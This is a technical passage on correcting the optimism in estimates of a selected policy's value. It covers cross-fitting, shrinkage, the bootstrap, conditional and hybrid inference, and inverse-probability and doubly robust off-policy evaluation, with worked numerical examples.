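Van Hasselt also conjectured a lower limit for this error. With equal halves, it is minus the square root of the summed variances of the options' averages in one half. For two policies with 200 people each per half, the limit is −0.1. The actual shortfall is much smaller, peaking at 0.017 when the true gap between the two policies is about 0.075. An analyst who uses cross-fitting to judge whether any tested policy beats a default will therefore tend to understate the best one's value, but only slightly in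 a case like this.

### The standard error

The fold estimates are not independent, because each record is used both to evaluate one policy and to choose others. In the ten-policy example with two folds, each fold's estimate has a standard error of 0.071. If the two estimates were independent, their average would have a standard error of 0.071/√2 = 0.050, but the correct figure is about 0.056.

To derive it, let J be the number of policies, all with a true value of zero. Let s be the standard error of one policy's estimate in one half, and m the average of the highest of J standard normal draws. There are two cases:

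- With probability 1/J, the same policy leads in both halves. Each half-estimate is then the highest of J estimates, so it averages ms.
- With probability (J − 1)/J, different policies lead. Each half-estimate then belongs to a policy that did not lead in the half used to evaluate it. Which policy leads depends only on the differences between the estimates, so knowing the leader does not change the average of all J estimates, which remains zero. Since the leader averages ms, each of the others averages −ms/(J − 1).

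Once the leaders are given, the half-estimates are independent, because they come from different halves. The average of their product is then the product of their averages. Both half-estimates average zero overall, so their covariance is the average product over the two cases:

(1/J) × (ms)² + ((J − 1)/J) × (ms/(J − 1))² = m²s²/(J − 1).

For ten policies m is 1.54, which gives a correlation of 1.54²/9 = 0.26. The variance of the average is s²(1 + 0.26)/2, so its standard deviation is 0.056, which is still lower than the 0.071 of a single split. For two policies the correlation is 1/π, or 0.32, which agrees with a derivation by Berman and colleagues for two tied arms.

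Correcting the standard error only partly fixes a significance test. In experiments with ten useless policies, an analyst who uses the uncorrected standard error of 0.050 will find a significant gain about 7% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. Using the corrected value of 0.056 lowers this only to about 5%, because the estimate is not normally distributed. Many of its high values come from the experiments in which the same policy leads in both halves. A single split keeps the error rate at 2.5%.

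More folds bring the estimand closer to the value of the deployed policy, but they can make the estimate less precise. For two tied policies, the same argument with the other K − 2 folds held fixed gives a correlation of 1/(π√(2K − 3)) between any two fold estimates. Each correlation falls as K grows, but the number of pairs rises faster. With n people per policy and a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the cross-fitted estimate is

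(1/n) × [ 1 + (K − 1) / (π√(2K − 3)) ].

The table sets this cost against the gain, with 400 people per policy.

| Number of folds | Share of data used for each choice | Average estimate when the gap is 0.1 (deployed policy: 0.092) | Standard error when the policies tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.090 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.091 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.092 | 0.071 |

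When the policies are tied, twenty folds give an estimate no more precise than a single split into halves. Five folds remove most of the shortfall in this example, so there is little reason to use many more. If one policy is far ahead, the choice hardly ever changes between folds, and the standard error is close to 0.050 for any number of folds.

Prediction models have the same problem, sometimes more severely. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification task with 90 records and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of this variance, so Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which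 repeats the procedure within subsamples to measure how far off its estimates are. In many of their examples, the resulting intervals had about the right coverage.

With two folds, an analyst can also safely report the average of the two estimates' standard errors, which is 0.071 in the ten-policy example, because the standard error of the averaged estimate cannot exceed it, whatever the correlation between the two. This gives up the precision that cross-fitting gained, but the estimate still uses both halves of the data.

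### Confidence intervals when policies tie

The formulas above require knowing which policies are tied, which an analyst never knows. One solution is to use each fold to evaluate only a policy learned on earlier folds. With ten folds in random order, for example, the analyst learns a policy on the first five and evaluates it on the sixth, then learns a new policy on the first six and evaluates it on the seventh, and so on up to the tenth.

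Given all the earlier folds, the error of each new estimate averages zero. The errors of different folds are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add, whether or not any policies tie. The estimand is the average value of the five policies the analyst learned.

In the two-policy example, evaluation uses the 200 people in the last five folds, so the standard error is 0.071, the same as with a single split into halves. Each policy is chosen using 50% to 90% of the data instead of 50%, which raises the average estimate from 0.084 to 0.088. Starting the evaluation at the second fold lowers the standard error to 0.053, but the early policies are chosen using very little data, and the average estimate drops to 0.082.

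Ties cause a different problem for a confidence interval for the value of the best policy, as opposed to a learned one. When one of two policies is clearly better, the higher of their two averages is approximately normal in large samples. At a tie, it behaves like the maximum of two normal variables, which is not normal. Berman and colleagues first test whether the policies appear to be tied, then use the result to choose between two critical values for a likelihood-based interval. For 95% coverage, these are about 3.84 without a tie and 4.25 with one.

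They prove that the interval has the right coverage in large samples for any fixed gap between the policies, including zero. The guarantee does not extend to gaps that shrink in step with the standard error as the sample grows, so it is less useful for near-ties, where the preliminary test is most likely to be wrong. In their simulations, the interval still stayed close to 95% coverage at every gap they tried, while intervals from two-fold cross-fitting had too little coverage in small samples with tied policies.

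### Repeating the random division

The cross-fitted estimate still depends on how the records are randomly divided into folds. For two tied policies with 400 people each, the two-fold estimate from one data set typically has a standard deviation of 0.034 across random divisions. Averaging over many divisions removes this noise and lowers the overall standard error from 0.057 to 0.046. The estimand stays the same, because each repetition still chooses a policy using half the data.

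The number of divisions needed depends on how closely two analysts of the same data should agree. If each averages the results over R divisions, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.034/√R. Keeping that difference below 0.01 in 95% of cases takes about 90 divisions. Far fewer are enough when one policy is clearly better than the others, because the choice then rarely changes between divisions.

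Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, turn this into a procedure. The analyst sets an error rate and a bound on the acceptable difference between results, then keeps adding new splits until a stopping rule is met. If two people run the procedure on the same data, the chance that their results differ by more than the bound is approximately the chosen error rate. This makes the result reproducible, but two analysts can still agree closely on an estimate that is far from the truth.

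Another way to combine repeated single splits is to take the median of the estimates and the medians of the lower and upper ends of their confidence intervals. Suppose every split has the same estimand, for example because all the policies have equal value. Each 95% interval misses it in 5% of experiments, so on average 5% of the intervals from one data set miss. Half or more of them can therefore miss in at most 10% of experiments, since otherwise the average would exceed 5%. The interval between the median endpoints misses only if at least half of the separate intervals do, so its coverage is at least 90%. Starting from 97.5% intervals guarantees at least 95%. If different splits lead to policies with different values, there is no single target and this argument does not apply.

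### Decision rules across many weak experiments

Large technology companies run so many experiments (Netflix runs thousands a year) that they need a standing rule for deciding which arm to launch. The rule might be to launch the arm with the largest statistically significant gain in some short-term metric. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) ask how much such a rule, applied to a company's past experiments, would have improved the outcome the company ultimately cares about, such as long-term retention.

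The obvious estimate applies the rule to each past experiment and adds up the winners' observed gains. This estimate suffers from the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company has run 100 experiments like the ten-policy example. The winners' observed gains average about 0.077, with a standard error of only 0.003, although the true gain is zero. More experiments of the same size would shrink the standard error but not the bias. The bias shrinks only if each experiment includes more people, and a company has a limited number of users to divide among its experiments.

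Chou and colleagues therefore cross-fit within each experiment. They divide its participants into folds, apply the rule to all folds but one, measure the winning arm's outcome on the remaining fold, and average over folds and experiments. In the example with 100 experiments and two folds, the average would be zero with a standard error of 0.0056. If the experiments are independent, an analyst can estimate this standard error from the spread between them, without modeling the correlation between folds.

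The correction matters most when the rule relies on a proxy, a metric that is easier to move or measure than the final outcome. For example, very active users may also stay subscribed longer. If one arm happens to receive more of them, both its activity and its retention look better, and a rule based on activity will tend to pick that arm. The uncorrected estimate of the rule's effect on retention then includes a gain that came from the chance imbalance. In a separate fold, the imbalance is independent of which arm the rule picked. In simulations by Chou and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate ranked a poor proxy above a good one when the experiments were small, while the cross-validated estimate ranked them correctly at every size.

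Some downward bias remains because the rule uses less data than it would in practice. Chou and colleagues recommend checking whether the estimate changes with the number of folds. They warn that leaving out even one person can matter when an experiment is barely large enough to detect a difference.

They also show that this bias can vanish exactly if the number of participants M is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean M₀, as it might when a company enrols a fixed share of visitors for a set period. Let f(t) be the average value of the rule's choice with t participants. Leaving out one person at a time and adding up the M results gives M × f(M − 1) on average. For a Poisson variable,

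E[ M × f(M − 1) ] = M₀ × E[ f(M) ].

Dividing the sum by M₀ instead of M therefore gives the rule's average value at the full sample size. Larger experiments get more weight, which exactly offsets leaving one person out of each choice. This result holds on average over possible experiment sizes, so it does not contradict Shah and Li's proof that no unbiased estimator exists for a fixed number of records.

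Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 past Netflix tests, most of which tried to increase engagement through changes such as better recommendations. They compared the existing launch rule with two new ones based on an improved proxy. The first required a significant gain in the new proxy. The second launched the arm with the highest gain in the new proxy if either the old or the new proxy showed a significant gain. In the uncorrected estimates, the second, more permissive rule appeared much better than the first, but after cross-validation the two looked comparable. The cross-validated estimates stayed stable as the number of folds increased, which suggests that little downward bias remained.

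The permissive rule would have increased the cumulative gain by an estimated 33% over the existing rule, with a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09 depending on the number of folds. Chou and colleagues recommended the rule because the potential gain was large and the drawbacks of switching were modest, and Netflix adopted it. The 33% may be slightly optimistic because the rule was picked from several candidates on the same 123 tests. More experiments reduce this optimism when choosing between rules, though not when choosing between arms, because each rule's estimate is an average over all the experiments.

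## Corrections that use all the data

An analyst who cannot spare a holdout can choose and evaluate on the same records, then estimate the optimism and remove it, or widen the confidence interval to allow for it. These methods all assume that each policy's estimate was unbiased before anyone picked the highest. If a faulty outcome measure inflates every estimate by 0.05, these corrections leave that 0.05 in place.

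### Shrinkage towards a common mean

Shrinkage moves every estimate towards the average of all the estimates, and moves the noisier ones further. Write x(k) for the estimate of policy k, s(k) for its standard error, x̄ for the average of all the estimates, and τ² for the variance of the true values across policies. The shrunk estimate is

w(k) × x(k) + (1 − w(k)) × x̄, where w(k) = τ² / ( τ² + s(k)² ).

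Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy has this form when the prior is normal. Berman and colleagues tested the empirical Bayes version, in which the analyst estimates τ² from the data. If all the standard errors are equal, the analyst subtracts s² from the observed variance of the estimates and uses zero if the result is negative.

Suppose that in one run of the ten-policy experiment the highest estimate is 0.09, the average is 0.01 and the variance of the ten estimates is 0.0040. Sampling noise accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of that variance, which leaves 0.0015 for τ². The weight is therefore 0.0015/0.0040 = 0.375, and the winner's estimate drops from 0.09 to 0.01 + 0.375 × 0.08 = 0.04. Over many repetitions with ten useless policies, the weight is zero in 56% of experiments, and every estimate then equals the common average. The average optimism falls from 0.077 to 0.011.

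If the groups differ in size, shrinkage can also change which group is chosen. With τ = 0.05 and a common mean of zero, an estimate of 0.10 from 100 people shrinks to 0.02, while an estimate of 0.08 from 400 people shrinks only to 0.04 and becomes the larger of the two.

Shrinkage removes the optimism completely if the true values follow a normal distribution with the mean and variance used in the formula. The shrunk estimate is then the average true value of all policies that would produce such data, so choosing by the data introduces no further error. Shrinkage works poorly for a policy whose true effect is far from the others'. If one of the ten policies has an effect of 0.2 and the rest have none, τ² is estimated at about 0.004 and the weight is about 0.62, so an accurate estimate of 0.20 shrinks to 0.13. The estimate of τ² is also very noisy when there are few policies.

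In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021) examined shrinkage in simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods. When they selected the top third of neighbourhoods in each area, the usual shrinkage reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the optimism by repeating the choice on resampled data. The analyst draws records from the original data at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then picks the policy with the highest average in the new sample. The original data stand in for the population, so each policy's original estimate serves as its true value. The optimism in the new sample is the chosen policy's average there minus its original estimate. The analyst averages this difference over a few hundred such samples and subtracts the result from the estimate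 for the policy that won on the original data.

This correction fails when the policies are equally good. Ten useless policies have the same true value, but noise makes their estimates differ. The resampling starts from a population in which those differences are real, and real differences reduce optimism, so the correction is too small.

Each resampled average contains the original noise plus fresh noise of the same size, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.05 = 0.071, and the expected maximum of ten is 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.109. The two kinds of noise contribute equally on average, so the fresh noise accounts for 0.054. The analyst subtracts 0.054, but the actual optimism is 0.077, so the corrected estimate is still 0.023 too high. When all the policies tie, the bootstrap removes 71% of the optimism (a fraction of 1/√2), however many policies there are. More data does not raise this fraction,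 because both kinds of noise shrink at the same rate.

The formal reason is that the standard theory of the bootstrap requires a smooth function, and the maximum of several averages has a kink where two of them are equal. One repair is to test first whether the policies are tied and, if they seem to be, to resample as if their values were equal. Another is to draw smaller samples, in which the noise is larger than the observed gaps between policies. Both add a setting that the analyst must choose, and Berman and colleagues found that the results depend on it. With 100 participants, they tried samples of 79 and 7 records, and the smaller samples often overcorrected, making the estimate too low.

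### Inference conditional on having won

If policy 1 won, its estimate must have been higher than the runner-up's. Given that it won and given the other estimates, its estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) use this to correct the estimate. Their corrected estimate is the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of the cut-off distribution. It is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever policy won. Replacing the median with the 2.5% and 97.5% points gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

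The correction depends on how close the runner-up's estimate is to the winner's. The table shows the correction for a winner with an estimate of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.05.

| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 |
| 0.065 | 0.036 |
| 0.080 | −0.075 |
| 0.089 | −1.64 |

The correction almost vanishes when the runner-up is far behind, which is an advantage over methods that always make the same adjustment, but it becomes absurdly large when the runner-up is close. If the true value is far below the cut-off, the few estimates that exceed the cut-off tend to do so only barely, because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply. An estimate just above the cut-off therefore suggests a low true value but hardly limits how low it could be. Even in the second row, the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.18, more than twice the width of the uncorrected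 one. Near-ties produce intervals so long that their expected length is infinite.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) states the same weakness as a rule. At the 10% level, the conditional test finds a real effect only if the winner's p-value is less than a tenth of the next smallest. If two policies are equally effective and have equally strong evidence, each would therefore keep the test from detecting the other.

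Hybrid inference limits how large the correction can be. The analyst first computes simultaneous intervals, one for each policy, wide enough that all of them contain the true values with high probability, such as 99.5%. The analyst then does the conditional calculation under the added assumption that the winner's true value lies in its interval. For ten policies, each interval extends 3.48 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the hybrid estimate in the example cannot fall below 0.09 − 0.174 = −0.084. If one policy is far ahead, the hybrid interval is at most about 2% wider than the uncorrected one. But hybrid inference doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for each particular winner. Coverage is 95% on average over the policies that might have won, and it can be far lower in the rare experiments won by a very poor policy.

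Andrews and colleagues applied both methods to a fundraising experiment that Dean Karlan and John List published in 2007. A charity wrote to 50,083 previous donors, offering some of them one of 36 combinations of matching terms and suggested donations. The best combination raised $1.52 per letter and the next best $1.51.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
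| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

Donations cannot be negative, so the conditional estimate is useful here only as an upper limit. The hybrid estimate is possible but implausible, since the 33,396 people who received any matching offer gave $0.92 on average. Shrinkage would use that average, whereas the conditional and hybrid methods use the other arms only to set the cut-off and the width of the simultaneous interval. In simulations based on the same data, the uncorrected estimate was typically $0.61 too high and the hybrid estimate $0.18 too low. Their median absolute errors were nearly the same, at $0.61 and $0.64, so the correction reduced bias without improving accuracy.

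A newer approach adds a little randomness to the choice, so that a near-tie constrains the winner's estimate less sharply. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report shorter intervals than existing methods produce, with choices almost as good as picking the highest estimates.

### Intervals that focus on close competitors

Simultaneous intervals cover all the candidates at once, so the winner's interval is valid no matter how the analyst chose the winner. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate equally among the ten policies. Each interval then extends 2.81 standard errors, or 0.140, to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.098 for an uncorrected interval. These intervals are wider than necessary if most of the policies never had a chance of winning.

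Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, concentrate the correction on policies close to the top. In the simpler of their two versions, the analyst finds the lower end of the interval as follows:

1. Divide the error rate equally among the remaining policies and compute the half-width r that this requires.
2. Find the policy furthest behind the winner. If it trails by 4r or less, stop and use r.
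3. Otherwise remove it, and subtract from the error rate the small probability that noise in its estimate exceeds a third of (gap − r). Return to step 1.

The upper end uses a similar rule that removes policies that trail by more than 2r. The interval therefore extends further down than up, which suits an estimate that is probably too high.

In the ten-policy example, 4r is 0.56 and useless policies rarely trail by more than 0.25, so the analyst removes none and gets the Bonferroni interval. If eight of the ten trailed by 0.7, the procedure would remove all eight, and the interval's lower end would be 0.113 below the estimate instead of 0.140. When one policy is far ahead of the others, the interval approaches the uncorrected one.

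The method needs only a bound on how often each estimate misses by a given amount. The errors need not be normal, and they can depend on each other in unknown ways, as when an analyst tests many prediction models on the same records. If the bound is the same for every estimate, the interval also covers the value of the truly best policy, so it covers both of the targets that Berman and colleagues distinguish. But it does not give a corrected point estimate. If the errors are normal with known correlations, Zrnic and Fithian expect the hybrid method to usually be more precise, except when many candidates are clearly inferior. They suggest using their interval as the first step of the hybrid method.

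### Many uncertain quantities and little data on each

Some decisions, such as setting a price for every type of customer, depend on hundreds or thousands of separate quantities, each measured only a few times. Vishal Gupta and Paat Rusmevichientong proved in 2021 that a holdout, five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can all perform poorly in this setting, even for very simple problems.

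*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) illustrates this with 100 projects. Fourteen are worth 1 each and the other 86 are worth −1 each. The analyst has three measurements of each project, with a variance of 2, and adopts every project whose average measurement is positive.

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Estimated value, same data | 18.36 |
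| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues' correction | 2.95 |
| True value of the adopted projects | 2.97 |

Cross-validation makes the policy look worse than adopting nothing. The cause is the change of estimand described in the previous section, which is small when leaving out a fold hardly affects the choice. Here, leaving out one measurement removes a third of the data on every project. The analyst then wrongly rejects a good project 16% of the time instead of 11%, and wrongly adopts a bad one equally often. A policy learned from two measurements has a true value of −1.87, so the cross-validated estimate is nearly right for that policy, but the analyst will use one learned from all three. Adding more projects would not help, because each would still have only three measurements.

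Gupta and colleagues keep all the data for the choice and estimate the optimism from how the optimal value responds to noise. Suppose every estimate has normal noise with standard deviation σ. More noise raises the highest value that the analyst can reach on paper, because there are more lucky estimates to exploit. For a policy that simply optimizes the estimates,

optimism = σ × (the rate at which the average optimal value on paper rises with σ).

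This holds because a slight increase in σ moves each estimate in proportion to its noise. The optimal value changes by the sum of these movements over the adopted projects, and the optimism is the sum of the noise over the same projects.

In the example, σ is √(2/3) = 0.816, and the average value on paper rises at a rate of 18.85. The optimism is 0.816 × 18.85 = 15.39, and subtracting it from 18.36 gives the true value of 2.97. An analyst with a single data set does not know this rate but can estimate it by changing the noise by a small amount h. A smaller h reduces the correction's bias but increases its variance.

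The method requires unbiased, roughly normal estimates and an objective that adds up the quantities, each multiplied by a decision. It also needs a policy that changes little when one estimate changes, so that errors average out over many quantities, which they can't be relied on to do when there are only a few. Under further conditions on how the decisions constrain each other, Gupta and colleagues prove that the relative error vanishes as the number of quantities grows, even if the amount of data on each stays fixed. In a case study of ambulance dispatch in Ontario, the bias of cross-validation persisted as the problem grew, while the bias of their correction approached zero.

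### Estimating the bias without solving the problem again

Leave-one-out cross-validation is also slow when each decision comes from a large optimization problem, because the analyst must solve the problem once for every record. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* replaces these repeated solutions with a formula. The formula applies to decisions, such as stock levels or portfolio weights, that depend smoothly on fitted parameters.

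The analyst here minimizes a cost, so optimism makes the estimated cost too low. It arises because each record pulls the fitted parameters towards values that suit that record. Let h(i) be the cost of the decision on record i, and g(i) the rate at which that cost changes with the parameter. Let d(i) be the record's influence, defined so that including the record moves the fitted parameter by about d(i)/n. The corrected cost is

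(1/n) × the sum of h(i) − (1/n²) × the sum of g(i) × d(i).

The second term adds up how much each record's cost fell because that record was included in the fit. With several parameters, the analyst multiplies g and d for each one and adds the products.

Suppose a shop sets its stock to the average demand over 100 past days, and its daily cost is the squared difference between stock and demand. If demand has a standard deviation of 1, the average cost is 0.99 on the past days and 1.01 on new days. Here g(i) is 2 × (stock − demand) and d(i) is demand − stock, so their product averages about −2 and the formula adds the missing 0.02. Five-fold cross-validation would give 1.0125, slightly too high because each fit uses only 80 days.

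The formula and leave-one-out cross-validation agree closely in large samples, but the formula requires solving the problem only once. One test used 100 records to choose how cautious to make a portfolio of 40 assets. Choosing by the uncorrected estimate would have meant adding no extra caution, and five-fold cross-validation overstated the cost. The formula tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting.

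However, the analyst must be able to calculate g and d, which is impossible for a policy learned by an undocumented process. The theory also requires a single best parameter value and approximately normal errors around it. It allows some cost functions with kinks, but it doesn't cover a choice among ten separate policies, where a small change in the data can change which one is chosen.

### Which method does best

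Berman and colleagues used simulated experiments to compare most of the methods for choosing among separate policies. Their main design had two policies, 20 to 100 participants in total, and a true difference between the policies ranging from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. They ran 20,000 experiments for each combination of settings. The table summarizes their recommendations. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, so it increases with both bias and variance.

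| Target | No gap | Gap of 0.2 to 0.5 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bias, value of the chosen policy | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Uncorrected |
| Low bias, value of the best policy | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected |
| Low mean squared error | Shrinkage or bootstrap | Shrinkage or uncorrected | Uncorrected |
| Accurate coverage | Single split | Hybrid or likelihood-based interval | Uncorrected |
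| Low regret | Any | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

No method is best in every case. Cross-fitting has little bias when the policies are nearly equal, but its extra variance raises its mean squared error. When the gap between policies is large, there is little optimism to remove, and any correction mostly adds noise. The uncorrected method and the bootstrap tie for the lowest regret because both use all the data to choose a policy.

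The gaps in the table apply only to experiments with 10 to 50 people per policy, where a gap of 0.8 is between 2.5 and 5.7 standard errors. With 400 people per policy, a gap of 0.2 is four standard errors and belongs in the last column. An analyst should therefore judge a gap in standard errors, remembering that the observed gap is probably larger than the true one.

Berman and colleagues also simulated experiments like those on Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten policies and a yes-or-no outcome. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few policies, but shrinkage and the bootstrap did relatively better as the number grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few policies, and the bootstrap had the lowest with many. The hybrid interval and their own likelihood-based interval both had close to 95% coverage. In smaller two-policy experiments with yes-or-no outcomes,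 the hybrid interval covered the true value too rarely, so the likelihood-based interval is safer.

### Splitting or correcting

A correction requires a record of every candidate's estimate and standard error, including candidates dropped along the way. If a team tried 50 useless policies but reports only the best ten, a correction for ten removes only 1.54 of the 2.25 standard errors of optimism. A holdout needs no such record, so it is the better choice whenever the search was informal or complicated.

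Correcting is more attractive when the candidates form a short, fixed list and their estimates are simple averages. The organisation can then adopt the policy that did best on all the data, which avoids the extra regret of choosing on only part of it. A reasonable report would give the shrunk estimate as the forecast, with a hybrid or Zrnic and Fithian interval. The analyst should choose the correction before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable of several would bring back some of the optimism.

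An organisation that has already split its data can also combine the two approaches. The usual holdout estimate leaves out the first part of the data, which still contains information about the chosen policy's value. Andrews and colleagues recover some of this information by applying the conditional method to the first part and combining the result with the holdout. Their intervals remain valid for the policy chosen using the first part and outperform those from the holdout alone.

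## Evaluating a policy from logged decisions

In the examples so far, some people in the experiment had received the chosen policy, and their average outcome served as an estimate of its value. When a policy tailors actions to people's features, there is often no such group. Instead, the organisation has a log of past decisions that records each person's features, the action taken and the outcome, but not what would have happened under any other action. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the ad it displayed, but has no such information about the ads it didn't display.

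A holdout keeps the choice of policy separate from its evaluation. But like the rest of the log, it lacks outcomes for actions that weren't taken, so the analyst still has to account for people whose logged action differs from the one the new policy would take.

Suppose a shop gave discounts at random, with different probabilities for new and regular customers. Its holdout contains 200 records. To keep the arithmetic simple, the averages in the table equal the true average outcomes.

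| Customers | Logged action | Probability of that action | People | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Discount | 0.2 | 20 | $8 |
| New | No discount | 0.8 | 80 | $5 |
| Regular | Discount | 0.5 | 50 | $10 |
| Regular | No discount | 0.5 | 50 | $12 |

The shop wants to know the value of giving the discount to new customers only. Half the customers are new, so that value is (8 + 12)/2 = $10, compared with $8.30 under the old policy. The logged action matches the new policy for 70 people, whose plain average is $10.86. This average is too high because regular customers, who spend more, make up 50 of the 70.

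### Three estimators

Here x is a person's features, a is the logged action, y is the outcome and π(x) is the action the new policy would take. The old policy took the logged action with probability q, and a model predicts the outcome as f(x, a).

Model-based evaluation, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, averages the model's predictions for the new policy's actions:

(1/n) × the sum of f( x, π(x) ).

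Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only the records in which the logged action agrees with the new policy. Each has a weight W of 1/q, and all other records have a weight of zero. The estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of W × y.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted prediction errors:

(1/n) × the sum of [ f( x, π(x) ) + W × ( y − f(x, a) ) ].

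Suppose that, in the example, an analyst has fitted a poor model on other data that ignores the discount and predicts $5.60 for every new customer and $11 for every regular one. Model-based evaluation then gives $8.30 for any policy, so it shows no gain from the new one. IPW gives each matching new customer a weight of 5 and each matching regular customer a weight of 2, which yields (20 × 5 × 8 + 50 × 2 × 12)/200 = $10. The doubly robust estimate is 8.30 + (20 × 5 × 2.40 + 50 × 2 × 1)/200 = $10, so the correction offsets the model's error.

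Of the two correct estimators, the doubly robust one is more precise here. If 25 new customers had happened to get the discount instead of 20, IPW would have given $11 and the doubly robust estimator $10.30. If individual spending has a standard deviation of $2 within each row of the table, the standard error is $1.03 for IPW and $0.36 for the doubly robust estimator, even with this poor model. A perfect model would lower the doubly robust standard error to $0.26. Adding $100 to everyone's spending would not change the comparison between policies, but it would make the IPW estimate much noisier. Subtracting a prediction first largely avoids this.

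### Why known probabilities and a split are enough

Take a person whose true average outcome under the new policy's action is μ, and let q now be the probability that the old policy took that action. With probability q the record matches, and the IPW term then averages μ/q. Otherwise it is zero. The overall average is q × μ/q = μ. For the doubly robust estimator, the same calculation gives

f + q × (μ − f)/q = μ.

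The prediction f cancels, so a bad model adds noise but no bias. This argument has three requirements:

- The probabilities are known, and the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy takes.
- The analyst chose the policy without using the holdout's actions or outcomes.
- The analyst fitted the model without using them either.

A split satisfies the last two requirements. The analyst can learn both the policy and the outcome model from the first part of the data, because the cancellation holds for any f. The old policy can change over time, even in response to earlier outcomes, if the system records the probability of each action when it takes that action. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proves that the learned policy may also depend on the features of the people in the holdout.

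Model-based evaluation has no correction term, so any error in its predictions carries over to the estimate. Sample splitting does not remove these errors, as a later section explains.

### Rare actions and effective sample size

IPW and the doubly robust estimator rely on overlap, meaning that the old policy took the new policy's actions reasonably often. A common measure of overlap is the effective sample size,

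( the sum of W )² / ( the sum of W² ).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. In the example, the weights sum to 200 and their squares to 700, so the effective sample size is 200²/700, or about 57. This is less than the 70 matching records because their weights are unequal.

Suppose the old policy gave new customers the discount with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2. On average, only two of the 100 new customers match, each with a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to 7.7 even though 52 records match. There is a 13% chance that no new customer received the discount. IPW would then count all their spending as zero and give about $6, and the estimate alone would not show that half the customers are missing. If the old policy never gave new customers the discount, IPW would always make this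 error, and the doubly robust estimator would rely on the model alone for them.

An analyst can predict the effective sample size before collecting any outcomes. As a share of all records, it is about 1 divided by the average of 1/q, where q is the old policy's probability of taking the new policy's action. In the original example, the average is 3.5, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the records.

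Li measured how poor overlap affects IPW in a benchmark of policies that treat a fixed share of people. In the comparison with the strongest contrasts, the old policy used the same scores as the new one, used a different model's scores, or was chosen without regard to the new policy. Across these three cases, in that order, the median effective sample size fell from 56% to 42% to 19% of the records, and the share of settings in which IPW was off by more than 10% rose from 8% to 13% to 32%. Effective sample size was much less useful to an analyst with only one log, who could barely use it to tell which policies' estimates were reliable.

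A common remedy is to cap large weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In Li's benchmark, no weight could exceed 50, and capping did not help because the noise came from many moderately large weights. When Li allowed weights of up to 200, capping them at 50 reduced the median error of IPW from 11.1% to 9.0% of the true value.

*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) proposes a way to choose the cap, or the estimator itself, from the data. The analyst repeatedly divides the log at random, applies each candidate estimator to one part, and compares the result with an IPW or doubly robust estimate from the other part. The analyst then picks the candidate with the smallest average squared difference. This procedure chooses a method for evaluating one fixed policy, so it does not remove the optimism that comes from having chosen that policy on the same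 log.

### When the probabilities must be estimated

Many organisations never recorded the probabilities behind their decisions, so an analyst has to estimate them from the features in the log. If the estimate is r instead of the true q, the average error of the doubly robust estimator for a person is

( f − μ ) × ( 1 − q/r ).

The error is zero if either the prediction or the probability is right, which explains the name "doubly robust". If each is off by about 10%, the estimate is off by about 1%. Suppose the shop estimates the probability of a discount for new customers as 0.25 instead of 0.2. IPW then gives $9.20, which is $0.80 too low. The doubly robust estimator, with the same poor model as before, gives $9.76, which is $0.24 too low.

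Li's benchmark shows a similar contrast. With exact probabilities, the average error in settings with known effects was 7.2% of the true value for IPW and 3.7% for the doubly robust estimator. With estimated probabilities, IPW's error rose to between 13.7% and 34.9%, depending on the probability model, while the doubly robust error stayed between 3.6% and 4.2%. The most flexible probability model increased IPW's error the most because it produced extreme weights. Li regards these as hard cases because the benchmark's logging rule was difficult to recover from the data, and a simpler rule would cause smaller errors.

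The effective sample size can also mislead when the probabilities are estimated. When Li used the same estimated probability of treatment for everyone, the least reliable logs looked the safest by this measure. Because the weights varied so little, the measure mostly reflected how often the two policies agreed. They agreed most often in the logs where the true probabilities were most extreme, and where a constant estimate was therefore most wrong.

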